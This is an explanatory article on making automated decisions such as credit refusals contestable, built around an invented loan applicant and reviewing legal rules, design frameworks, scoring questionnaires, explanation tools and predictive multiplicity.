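# Designing automated decision systems to be contestable

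## What does it mean for an automated decision to be contestable?

A system is contestable if people can challenge its decisions or its design and get wrong decisions changed. The term is mostly applied to software that decides, or helps officials and employees decide, who gets a loan, a welfare payment or a job interview, and whose post or account stays online. A small research field on contestability has developed since the late 2010s, drawing on law, philosophy and human-computer interaction, and its researchers do not all use the term in the same way.

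An invented case illustrates the differences. Ines has worked in a hospital laundry for six years. She applies online to her bank, in an EU country, for a loan of €9,000 to buy a used car. The bank buys employment records from a data supplier, whose file wrongly shows that her job ended in March. The hospital moved its payroll to another company that month, and the supplier took the last payslip from the old company to mean that her job had ended. The bank's scoring software therefore counts zero months in current employment, her score falls below the cut-off, and the software rejects her application within seconds, before anyone at the bank has looked at it. The bank's letter gives insufficient employment history as the only reason.

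The refusal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software makes, or that a person makes relying on software's output. Ines is the decision subject. The bank is the operator because it uses the system and answers for its decisions, even though the bad record came from a supplier and another firm may have built the model. If Ines asks the bank to reconsider this particular refusal, she makes an appeal, and whoever decides the appeal is the reviewer. The reviewer could be a bank employee, an outside body such as an ombudsman, or another program. If Ines could only complain through a web form whose inbox nobody with authority reads, the refusal would not be contestable, because the definition also requires a way to get wrong decisions changed.

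### Explanation, justification and recourse

A bank could offer Ines several things that resemble a way to contest its refusal, with different results for her. The most familiar is an explanation of how the software reached the decision. One common type, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, the bank might tell Ines that the software would have approved the loan if she had spent twelve months in her current job. She can use that explanation because she knows how long she has worked at the hospital and can see that something is wrong. But *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. It may also be true that the software would have approved her with €400 more in monthly income. If the bank had sent her that explanation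 instead, she would have learned nothing about the false record. Neither explanation, on its own, gets anybody to change the refusal. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) holds that contestability concerns what people can do about a decision, beyond what they can understand of it.

A justification gives the reasons a decision is acceptable under the rules that apply. The bank could tell Ines that it may lawfully turn down people without steady work, that time in a job predicts repayment, and that it has tested its model on thousands of past loans. All of this could be true and the refusal could still rest on a mistake. Huang and Grote use "justification" for the broader question of whether it is defensible to use the model at all on everyone it will score. They point out that developers and operators have to show that a model is reliable,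 while in a dispute over one decision the person refused has to find the error.

Recourse, in this literature, means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. Ines would be advised to stay in one job for a year and then apply again. She has already stayed in one for six times that long, and if the supplier never corrects its file, she could wait the year and fail again. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes people seeking recourse, who take the decision as correct, from people contesting it, who take it as incorrect. Contesting, unlike recourse, also sets the applicant against the operator because, as Huang and Grote observe, the operator may lose trust or face liability if the applicant finds the error. Lawyers, however, usually use "recourse" to mean putting a wrong right, for instance through compensation, and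 Moreira and colleagues use it to mean disputing an outcome, which is close to the opposite of its meaning in computer science.

Ines needs a way to tell the bank that its record is false, send her payslips, and have someone with the necessary power correct the record and decide again. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence that should be enough to start a review from what should be enough to overturn the decision. A signed statement that she still works at the hospital might meet the lower standard, and her payslips the higher one. Huang and Grote base their own definition on the lower standard. They call a decision contestable when the person refused receives information good enough to support a demand that the operator revoke it. They treat a review procedure, and law to back it, as a background condition. But a designer can hardly take the procedure for granted, because information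 is of little use to Ines if nobody at the bank has to act on it.

### One decision or the whole system

Suppose Ines wins her appeal, and the bank corrects her record and lends her the money. Her colleagues in the laundry went through the same payroll change, and the supplier's file wrongly lists them all as out of work. Her appeal doesn't help them unless someone at the bank asks where the error came from. To help them, someone has to challenge the system: the supplier's way of inferring that a job has ended, the bank's choice to trust it, or perhaps the choice to give time in a job so much weight.

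Scholars disagree about whether contestability should cover both kinds of challenge. Huang and Grote limit it to single decisions because, they argue, the information needed to defend a model for a whole population may differ a lot from the information one refused person can use. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines a contestable system more broadly, as one that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. It offers a framework of five features and six practices for achieving this. The narrow definition is tidier and probably easier to test, but it would count the bank's system as contestable even if every worker in the laundry had to discover the same error separately. The broad definition is therefore more useful to anyone building such a system.

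People can challenge an automated decision system at different stages. After a refusal they can appeal, complain or sue. Before the bank switches the system on, it could show its plans to likely applicants, and one of them might ask what happens to people whose employer changes payroll company. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues for telling decision subjects about choices made during development, such as the choice of training data, so that they can contest those too. A person can also raise a challenge once the system is running but before it has refused them. *Contestability on the Margins*, from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, describes an American procedure in which applicants could explain their circumstances before administrators turned them down over a criminal record. If the bank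 had asked Ines what happened in March before refusing her, she would not have needed to appeal.

### How the idea developed

Early design work on contestability had professionals in mind. Tad Hirsch and colleagues wrote in 2017 about people challenging machine predictions, using the example of software that evaluates how well psychotherapists deliver therapy. The therapists were both the system's users and its decision subjects, and the danger was that someone would treat its output "as a blunt assessment tool". Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, list the remedies Hirsch's group proposed: testing the model to make it more accurate; making its output legible through explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace each result; training users; and continuing to monitor for systemic faults. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, also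 wrote about software that supports experts, and argued that contestability has distinct advantages over transparency and explainability, the two usual answers to opaque software.

A therapist can dispute a score she sees on her own screen, but Ines never sees the software, and her right to object comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives refusal of credit as an example. Operators may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's consent. If operators rely on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires them to provide at least human intervention,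 a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. It does not specify how a review should run. A loan officer who weighs the score along with the rest of the file takes a case outside the article, because the decision no longer rests "solely" on automated processing, but someone whose involvement is only nominal should not have that effect. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, recommends examining that person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

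Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, identified several weaknesses in the legal right to human intervention. Lawyers could not be sure whether it covered only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. People might lack the information to use the right, and the human who intervened might be biased. Almada proposed contestability by design, which makes the means of contesting decisions a requirement at each stage of a system's life. According to Lyons and colleagues, the proposal would involve a representative sample of stakeholders in the design, so that they catch risks early and fewer people need to appeal later.

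Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, asks what the word "contest" adds to Article 22(3), which already lists human intervention and the expression of a view. If it adds nothing, the right to contest is empty. On one reading, the safeguards even undermine each other, because a decision is no longer solely automated once a human has intervened, so the right to contest it might lapse. A company could exploit this by telling an employee to confirm whatever the software produced. Sarra avoids this problem by treating a decision that a human merely confirms as still automated, which preserves the right to contest it.

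Sarra draws the content of the right from Roman procedure, in which the parties called on witnesses to fix the terms of their dispute before a judge decided it. On this view, contesting a decision means exchanging arguments. Each side hears the other and can bring evidence, and someone equally distant from both makes the judgment. A bank employee who reruns Ines's score, finds the software working normally and confirms the refusal has intervened, but he has not responded to the evidence in her payslips. Sarra thinks Ines may also demand as much explanation as the dispute requires, which is sometimes a technical account of how the software got its result and sometimes the reasons why the bank should be entitled to rely on it. This reading gives "contest" a definite meaning, but it is demanding and only one scholar's, and Sarra concedes that the preamble and the regulators' guidelines don't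 say precisely what contesting involves.

Organisations that might one day have to run such procedures pictured something more familiar. In 2019 the Australian government consulted on an AI ethics framework that listed contestability among its eight principles. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that touched on contesting or redress. Respondents disagreed about whether contestability is a principle in its own right or a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. They did see it as protection for individuals against a more powerful decision-maker, and most imagined the procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as internal review, an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court, with a human deciding. Few considered building contestability into the system itself. Lyons and colleagues wonder whether respondents fell back on what they knew, and whether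 procedures made for human error will suit software that is opaque and makes decisions at scale. Most submissions came from academia and the private sector, so they are a poor guide to what people in Ines's position would want.

### Why let people contest, and where the reasons pull apart

The simplest reason to make decisions contestable is that some are wrong, and the person affected often knows something the operator does not, as Ines knows where she works. But if correcting errors is all that matters, appeals are only one tool among several. A bank that audited its supplier might fix more refusals, and sooner, than one that waited for applicants to write in. A KPMG forum made the related point in the Australian consultation that the burden of contesting should not rest solely on victims.

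Other reasons have less to do with accuracy. Lyons and colleagues connect contesting with dignity and autonomy, on the grounds that people should have some influence over decisions that significantly affect their lives. By that reasoning, the bank would owe Ines a hearing and an answer even if the supplier's record were right, and an appeal that ended in a second refusal would not have been a waste. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) gives two further reasons, legitimacy and control of power. The first draws on Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice, which holds that people accept authority when they have a say, are treated neutrally and respectfully, and receive explanations they can follow. On the second, the political theorists Philip Pettit and Pierre Rosanvallon argue that institutions of contestation keep those in authority continuously answerable, which requires more of them than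 accuracy.

An operator can serve some of these aims while neglecting the others, and legitimacy probably takes the least effort. Research reviewed in *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) indicates that people think a procedure is fairer when it includes a legitimate way to contest, and fairer still when a new decision-maker hears the appeal. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a study in which the ability to contest raised perceived procedural fairness, while human oversight had no detectable effect. These findings concern perception and don't show how many wrong decisions were corrected. The bank could pass Ines's appeal to a new, courteous officer who consults the same supplier's file and confirms the refusal. She might well think better of the bank, but she would still have no loan. Or the supplier could repair its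 file overnight and the software could approve her the next morning, which would correct the error without anyone having heard her.

When the concern is power, even repeated successful appeals may not be enough. The 14 experts on AI regulation interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) stressed that neither explanation nor contestation is effective if the policy behind a system is flawed. An appeal process can even protect such a policy. The AI Now Institute, a research body, found that governments cited their appeal processes as a reason to resist oversight and reform. In Australia, the "robo-debt" scheme continued despite successful challenges. Over four years, the government used software to match welfare payments against tax returns and sent people notices of debts, pressing them to prove that they owed nothing, although the law put the burden of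 proof on the government. Many of the people who received the notices never contested them. Lyons and colleagues recount that a tribunal overturned some of the debts for reasons that applied to the whole scheme, but the government kept using it. Only after a class action did the government concede that the system was unlawful and agree to refund payments.

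## What do design frameworks ask builders to provide?

Robo-debt had an appeal route, but the appeals did not stop the scheme. Ines's bank would need to build more than a complaints page if it wanted her case to help the rest of the laundry. Alfrink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, who proposed the broad definition of contestability, have listed what to build. They searched an academic database for papers from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned AI, design and some word for dispute. They excluded papers about competitions, kept those that described something a builder could act on, and followed citations in both directions to find more, which left them with 19. From these they collected the passages on what they call "active ingredients", grouped similar ones, and sorted the groups into five features of a system and six practices for developing one. Support for the features is uneven.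 Fourteen of the papers discuss human review, but only two discuss built-in safeguards.

### Five features and who uses them

Developers add built-in safeguards to limit what the software can do on its own. In one version, a second program outside the operator's control checks each decision, and the case goes to a person if the two programs reach different results. Suppose Ines has received her salary in an account at the same bank every month for six years, but the supplier's file shows no job. A second program that checked the account would find the payments and hold the refusal until an employee had reviewed it. But a program that relied on the supplier's file would reach the same result as the first, so this safeguard needs a separate source of data.

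Interactive controls are mainly for the bank's staff. A loan officer could replace the false zero with 72 months and run the score again, or override the refusal. The bank might also give applicants a more limited control, such as a box on the form for anything the software should take into account. Ines could use it to mention that her employer changed payroll company in March, though she would have to guess that this mattered.

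Explanations are mainly for decision subjects. Alfrink and colleagues want explanations to cover the operator's rules and the law as well as the model, and to include how to contest a decision. The bank's letter would then state that the software counted zero months in Ines's current job and that this number came from the supplier. It would also explain how the bank's rule used the number and where she could dispute it. Some of the papers also propose a "sandbox", in which people change the inputs and see the result. Ines could enter 72 months and see an approval, even if the bank never disclosed its full scoring rules.

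Decision subjects, or anyone acting for them, can make an intervention request. Ines could use one to show her payslips to a reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and more information than the software had. He also has to answer her arguments, so the framework, following Sarra, rules out leaving these requests entirely to software. Groups should be able to make requests too, because people can suffer the same harm because they belong to the same group. A trade union could file a single request for everyone in the laundry.

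Tools for scrutiny let decision subjects and outsiders, such as consumer groups or regulators, examine the system apart from any one decision. The bank might publish how the supplier infers that a job has ended, how often that inference is wrong, and how the software's refusals compare with those of loan officers. A consumer group that read this could ask about payroll changes before anyone in the laundry applied for a loan. If the supplier claimed its method was a trade secret, a trusted third party could inspect it in confidence.

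The six practices span the life of the system, and most of them fall to its developers. Before building the system, they assess the likely harm, settle who may contest what, and make contestability a condition for accepting the finished product. During design, people whom the system will affect argue with developers about which data to use and how to model it. The Delft group calls this an agonistic approach, after a school of political theory that treats conflict as a normal part of democracy. Developers test the system with such people before release, then monitor its results afterward and treat appeals as a sign that something may need repair. Two further practices continue throughout. Developers explain to staff and decision subjects what the software can and cannot do, and the system is open to outside oversight. For the laundry workers, monitoring after release probably matters most,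 because several appeals from one hospital would point to the payroll change.

The framework requires everyone to agree on how to settle disagreements about a system, but not on the system itself. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a company might therefore release a careless product and rely on appeals to catch the mistakes. To counter this, they would make operators account for the choices that led to each dispute, which operators can do only if they have recorded those choices. Alfrink and colleagues also assume that people have time to intervene, so the framework probably does not suit self-driving cars.

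### Wrong by what standard?

In *Beyond Explainability* (2021), one of the 19 papers, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer focus on justification, which they say must appeal to norms outside the system, such as a law or a published lending policy. Somebody who contests a decision is saying that it is wrong by some standard, so she needs to know the standard. Without an outside standard, the bank could tell Ines that the refusal was correct because her score fell below the cut-off, and that the cut-off was correct because the bank had chosen it.

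Suppose instead that the bank had committed in writing to refuse people for short employment only if they had been in their job for less than a year. Ines's payslips would then show at once that the refusal broke the bank's own rule. If she had in fact started the job in March, she could still argue that the rule was unreasonable. A general defence of the scoring model would not help her in either dispute, so the bank would have to apply the rule to her case. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further and argue that contestability depends less on transparency than on an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct.

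Henin and Le Métayer turned this idea into a formal framework, in which people contest decisions by reference to norms and justifications. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* objects that the framework is hard to implement, because somebody must first write out all the decision norms in logical form and rank the strength of possible arguments. For example, a lending policy that requires "steady employment" doesn't specify whether a person on unpaid leave qualifies, and the bank would have to decide in advance whether a payslip outranks a supplier's record. Machine-learning models add another problem, because formal logic cannot describe them. Henin and Le Métayer accept this and consider statistics a better way to assess such models, but good average results are weak evidence that the bank was right to refuse Ines.

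### Scoring contestability

Moreira and colleagues define contestability more broadly, as serving three purposes: letting people dispute outcomes, helping organisations find risks by studying patterns in those disputes, and making clear who is responsible for the system. To meet the second, Ines's bank would have to examine what her appeal had in common with others, even after it had lent her the money.

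They also give a formal definition with two conditions. For every decision and every stakeholder, the explanation must lead to at least one challenge that the stakeholder can make. The system must also be able to change in response, but the formula for this second condition requires only that, for each stakeholder, there is at least one input on which some challenge would succeed, either by correcting the decision or by changing the system. Read literally, this is a weak requirement, because the bank would meet it if Ines could win a challenge over some possible application, even if she could not win one over the application it actually refused.

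Moreira and colleagues offer a questionnaire that organisations fill in about eight properties of their own systems. The organisation divides its mark for each property by the maximum, multiplies the result by a weight, and adds up the eight products to get a score between 0 and 1. One of their worked examples is a bank much like Ines's. Its software refuses loans with brief reasons such as "insufficient credit history". Applicants can appeal only online and in English, and they often wait more than 30 days for an answer. Moreira and colleagues mark the bank's system as follows.

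| Property | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 7 of 10 | 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0.000 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 3 of 10 | 0.021 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 20 of 50 | 0.028 |

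The contributions add up to 0.51, although Moreira and colleagues report a total of 0.44. Their totals for two improved versions of the bank's system are also lower than the sums of the contributions. The bank gets the full score for safeguards even though it doesn't promise applicants that an appeal will not count against them, one of the protections this property is meant to cover.

The weights are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Explainability counts for more than four times as much as ease of contestation. The power to correct a decision is part of adaptivity, and a system that can neither correct its decisions nor learn from them scores zero there, which lowers its total by only 0.10. A bank that never changed a refusal could therefore score about 0.9 if it got top marks on everything else. This conflicts with Moreira and colleagues' own criteria, which require that contesting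 a decision be able to change the outcome. They acknowledge that the score rests on subjective assessments and may not suit every field.

Ines's bank would have different obligations under each framework. Moreira and colleagues would ask it to guarantee that an appeal won't harm her next application, publish figures on how appeals end, and protect the appeals channel against spam and attacks. The Delft list includes none of these, but it does include an exchange of arguments with a human reviewer and joint requests from groups, neither of which earns marks on Moreira and colleagues' questionnaire. To satisfy Henin and Le Métayer, the bank would have to write down the norms behind its refusals before Ines applied. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge the case for justifications when they review earlier work, but a bank could complete their questionnaire without offering one.

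### Trying the framework out in Amsterdam

The Delft group took its framework to officials who might have to apply it. In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) used it to make a two-minute video about an imagined car that drives around the city, photographs rubbish and helps direct the collection crews. In the video, people avoid public spaces because they feel watched, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its predictions go out of date. Residents read an explanation, contact the city and argue their case with an official. The city then changes the system, for example by having a person check the images before a crew sets out.

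Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed each one online, typically for 30 to 45 minutes. From the transcripts they identified 13 obstacles, several of which concern the residents who would contest decisions. Residents may not know that software played a part in a decision, and some are much more willing to complain than others. Affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than poorer ones and get better service as a result. Some officials therefore worried that adjusting the software after every complaint would give resourceful residents even more influence. Others said that a change prompted by one complaint could still be worth making if it benefited most people.

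The city's own organisation created other obstacles. Development teams were answering residents' emails although this was not their job, and the departments that used the systems tended to think they weren't responsible for handling disputes. The city had no way to use residents' corrections to retrain its machine-learning models. Supplier contracts typically ran for three years, and if the city decided partway through that it needed more transparency, it had to wait for the next tender. Ines's bank could face the same difficulty with the firm that sells it employment records. Staff time was also short. One official compared this with freedom of information requests, where the civil servants responsible were two years behind.

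The researchers used the interviews to draw a diagram of five "loops" through which disagreement can change a public system. Residents can contest a single decision, take part in developing the software, or take part in making the policy behind it. The other two loops carry information from accumulated appeals, one to developers and one to policy-makers, so that they can spot faults that no single appeal would reveal. Amsterdam had concentrated on individual appeals and on participation in development. A bank could similarly make someone responsible for noticing patterns among refused applicants, such as several who work at the same hospital.

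All of this comes from officials' first reactions to a short video. Ten of the 17 officials worked in innovation and research, mostly on pilot projects. The researchers did not interview any residents.

In a second study, *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) turned the framework into an infographic and gave it to 18 design practitioners in five workshops, paired with focus groups. The participants produced ten concept designs for making an existing public system more contestable. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, Alfrink's (2024) doctoral dissertation on this research, describes the system as a model that estimates the probability of housing fraud. Amsterdam began piloting it in 2020 to help staff screen reports of illegal holiday rentals.

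The infographic presents public AI as an arena for argument. The researchers chose a metaphor because they feared that designers given only guidelines might follow them and still build something contrary to their purpose. They concluded from the designs that two other metaphors, which they call the Black Box and the Sovereign, were competing with the arena, so the infographic evidently did not get everyone to picture the system in the same way.

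### Do the frameworks lead to fewer uncorrected errors?

Neither Amsterdam study could measure whether people got wrong decisions changed, because one used a video and the other produced sketches. Alfrink and colleagues said in 2022 that they had not validated their framework and that many of the papers behind it did not rest on tested interventions. Moreira and colleagues illustrate their score with worked examples but do not check whether systems with higher scores correct more mistakes. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) cites user studies, but only for evidence about how fair people think an AI system is. There appears to be no published evaluation, including from 2025 and 2026, showing that a deployed system built to any of these frameworks corrects more errors than an ordinary appeals process.

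Amsterdam has a working system with some of the features, although the city did not build it to a framework. Its parking cars read number plates and check whether drivers have paid. According to Alfrink, the city realised only after it started using the cars that some circumstances, such as unloading at the kerb, might excuse a driver. It then added a human review of the cases the software flags, and a website where drivers can see the photographs and object to a fine. These changes plausibly spare some drivers a wrongful fine and help others overturn one. To find out how many, the city would need an independent count of wrongful fines before and after the changes, since drivers who never object do not appear in the appeal figures. Ines's bank could run a similar test by having loan officers recheck a random sample of refusals against payslips and other outside evidence, then counting how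 many of the wrong ones its appeals process had corrected.

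## What evidence can show that a decision is wrong?

Loan officers rechecking a sample of refusals would first have to decide what makes a refusal wrong. Ines was refused because of a false record, but a bank can also refuse someone whose record is accurate and who would have repaid the loan. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König distinguish these cases and ask what evidence should lead an operator to reverse a decision, judged by the operator's own standards.

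### Three versions of one decision

Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay and to nobody else. Let y = 1 if Ines would repay her loan and y = 0 if she would not. The *normatively correct* decision is to lend to her if y = 1 and refuse if y = 0. "Normative" here refers to the bank's own aim, which need not be a good one.

The bank cannot know y in advance, so it relies on features, the facts it records about applicants, such as income and time in a job. Among people with the true features x, some proportion p(x) would repay. The bank wants to lend only where p(x) is above a threshold τ that it chooses. The *epistemically correct* decision is the one that a person's true features warrant at that threshold. In practice, the bank has only a model's estimate of the proportion, p̂, and the features on file, x̃, which may be false. It uses these to make the *actual decision*. The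 definitions below use 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d\* = y |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.90. Among people with Ines's real features, 96% repay, but the model's estimate, based on the false record, is 0.81, so the software refuses her. The refusal is epistemically wrong because 0.96 is above the threshold. It would still be epistemically wrong if she fell ill next year and defaulted, although it would then have been normatively correct. A refusal can also be epistemically correct but normatively wrong. If 85% of people with certain features repay, the bank correctly follows its own rule by refusing all of them, even though most would have repaid. Any threshold leads to some mistakes of this kind.

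### What explanations reveal

Many researchers expect explanation tools to help people find errors by showing where the software clashes with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on three popular tools. One is the counterfactual, such as the statement that Ines would have got the loan after twelve months in her job. Another, LIME, fits a linear formula to the model's output around one case to estimate whether each feature raised or lowered the result. The third, Anchors, looks for a short list of conditions that almost always produces the same decision in similar cases.

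In one experiment, a model trained on a public set of German credit data refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also indicated that, oddly, asking for more improved the applicant's chances. The researchers had picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. They had also let the model grow without limit, so it was right only 68% of the time. Approving everybody would have done slightly better, since 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks.

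Even a clash like this does not prove which of the two decisions is wrong, as one of their counterexamples shows. In it, a single feature x, between 0 and 1, equals an applicant's true chance of repaying, and the bank should approve applicants above 0.5 and refuse the rest. Its model estimates that chance as 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses the others. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while a neighbour at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. (The original puts the neighbour at 0.25, where the estimate falls exactly on the threshold.) The refused applicant can fairly complain that the bank treated two nearly identical people differently, but the error is the neighbour's approval, because both applicants are below 0.5.

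For a second applicant, at 0.80, the model again estimates 0.40 and refuses the loan, though it would approve someone at 0.74. The gap is the same size as before, so both applicants can point to a suspiciously close counterfactual. But this time the refusal is the mistake, since only the second applicant should have had the loan.

A clash with LIME is even weaker evidence. At 0.60 in the same example, the model's estimate wrongly falls as the true chance of repaying rises, yet the model correctly approves everyone nearby. A clash with Anchors can show that some nearby decision is wrong, but not which one. All of this also assumes that the applicant's common sense is right, and it may not be. For example, a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, however similar they are.

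Huang and Grote find counterfactuals more useful when the complaint is discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help him, but he would still have to show that his result reflected his illness and that the illness had little bearing on the work. A counterfactual showing that an applicant would have got an interview had she been white may be enough by itself, because the employer is not allowed to use race at all. She doesn't have to prove that the model misjudged how well she would do the job.

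The applicant needs to receive the right counterfactual, and the employer may prefer to send a different one. Checking every possibility also takes many tests, because some features might affect the result only in combination. For example, being white or being a man might make no difference alone, while being a white man would. With five yes-or-no features, there are 31 combinations to test. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker to help choose them.

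### Correcting the record and querying the model

Incorrect feature values are the most straightforward evidence for reversing a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a model makes epistemically correct decisions, and a person shows that her true features would have led it to a different decision, then the original decision was epistemically wrong. To use this argument, Ines needs to see the data the bank held about her and try other inputs in the model. A sandbox like the one in the Delft framework would provide this what-if access. If the model's estimate rises above 0.90 with the true 72 months, she has a strong case. If it stays below, the bank should still correct her record, but she needs another reason to overturn the refusal.

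The proof assumes that the model is right, which it might not be. In the one-feature example, if an applicant's file says 0.20 but the true value is 0.30, correcting the file would turn a refusal into an approval, even though 0.30 does not warrant a loan. The bank could hardly defend the refusal on that ground, because it would have to admit that the model it applies to everyone else is wrong. A false input that changes the result is therefore probably the strongest evidence an applicant can bring.

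What-if access would also let people look for other faults. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a legal right to this access, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. A person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access and could then make up to 50 queries. The operator would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision and run the queries on it. In Stewart's example, hiring software scores a 58-year-old woman at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 in a query, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference on appeal, but the result would not automatically reverse the rejection.

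Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. Among those that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who obtained none won 1 of 11. He cautions that this is not a causal effect, since lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. He also coded every case himself. In borderline cases, he counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so his measure of access partly reflects how good their claims were. Most of the cases concern evidence that people got through litigation or regulators, so they can't show how well a query tool would work.

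The usual objection to what-if access is that applicants could learn which answers to falsify, or could copy the model. Huang and Grote add that queries may expose private information from the training data, and that better-off people can more easily change their circumstances to suit a model. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a model's boundaries, and that American fair-housing testers have sent matched applicants to landlords since 1968 despite similar worries.

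Stewart's limit on queries may not protect a simple model. Many credit scorecards use logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. A scorecard with 20 features has 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen queries could reveal all of them if each returned an exact probability. Refused applicants could also pool their queries. To make this harder, the bank could return rounded scores, or only "approve" or "refuse", which would still be enough for Ines. How much gaming matters also depends on what people can fake. Ines would have to forge payslips, but somebody who learned what triggers a fraud alert could avoid it. For fraud detection, Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives make the queries.

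### When equally good models disagree

Suppose Rui, a porter at the same hospital, also applies for a loan. His record is accurate, but he has little saved and the software narrowly refuses him. The bank's developers made many choices when they trained the model. Some drew on expertise, such as the type of model, and others were arbitrary, such as the random number used to start the training. Different choices might have produced a model that was just as accurate overall but approved Rui. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for this kind of disagreement between similarly accurate models. They call a set of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

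Say the bank trains 100 such models, and 62 refuse Rui while 38 approve him. One of the two decisions is epistemically correct, though nobody knows which. If he should get the loan, 62 of the models are wrong about him. If he should not, 38 are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 38% chance of being wrong about Rui. In general, the chance of an error is at least the smaller of the two shares:

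P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)} ≈ min{0.38, 0.62} = 0.38

With 100 models the estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points, and on average it comes out slightly too low.

The theorem, also from Freiesleben and colleagues, bounds the chance that a randomly drawn model errs about Rui, but he wants to know whether this refusal was an error. If refusal is the correct decision, the bank got it right, whatever 38 other models would have decided. The split between the models cannot settle which decision is correct, and a majority for refusal hardly helps him. The bound also never exceeds 0.5, so it cannot show that a decision was more likely wrong than right. It can even be zero when the decision is wrong. The theorem assumes that the recorded features are true, but if the bank ran all 100 models on Ines's false record, all 100 might refuse her.

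The number also depends on who trains the models and how. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the same quantity the "conflict ratio". They created artificial data in which both outcomes were equally likely for half the cases, so good models ought to split evenly on them. 10,000 models trained on one fixed sample largely agreed even on those cases, but only 200 models, each trained on a different random resample, came close to the true level of disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues define comparable models as ones trained on the same dataset, so their estimate could be much too low. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly finds that disagreement depends on which random elements of training the researchers vary.

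A bank could therefore get a low number by changing only the random seed, while Rui's adviser could get a high one by admitting weaker models. Frohnapfel and colleagues counted any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy. In their test on American employment data, a model that was right 68% of the time could qualify alongside one that was right 78%, and a bank could reasonably deny that the two are equally good. Freiesleben and colleagues want the models drawn at random from plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to the applicant's features. It would be safer still if an auditor set the procedure before anyone applied.

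Disagreement between models can be modest when they must meet a stricter standard. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models to predict whether people leaving Catalan prisons would return. They also required the models to have similar error rates across groups and never to raise someone's predicted risk for making progress in rehabilitation. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people in the test, and pairs of models agreed 91% of the time on average. Most of the disagreement concerned people near the cut-off. Multiplicity therefore matters mainly to applicants like Rui. According to research cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), it also disproportionately affects minority groups.

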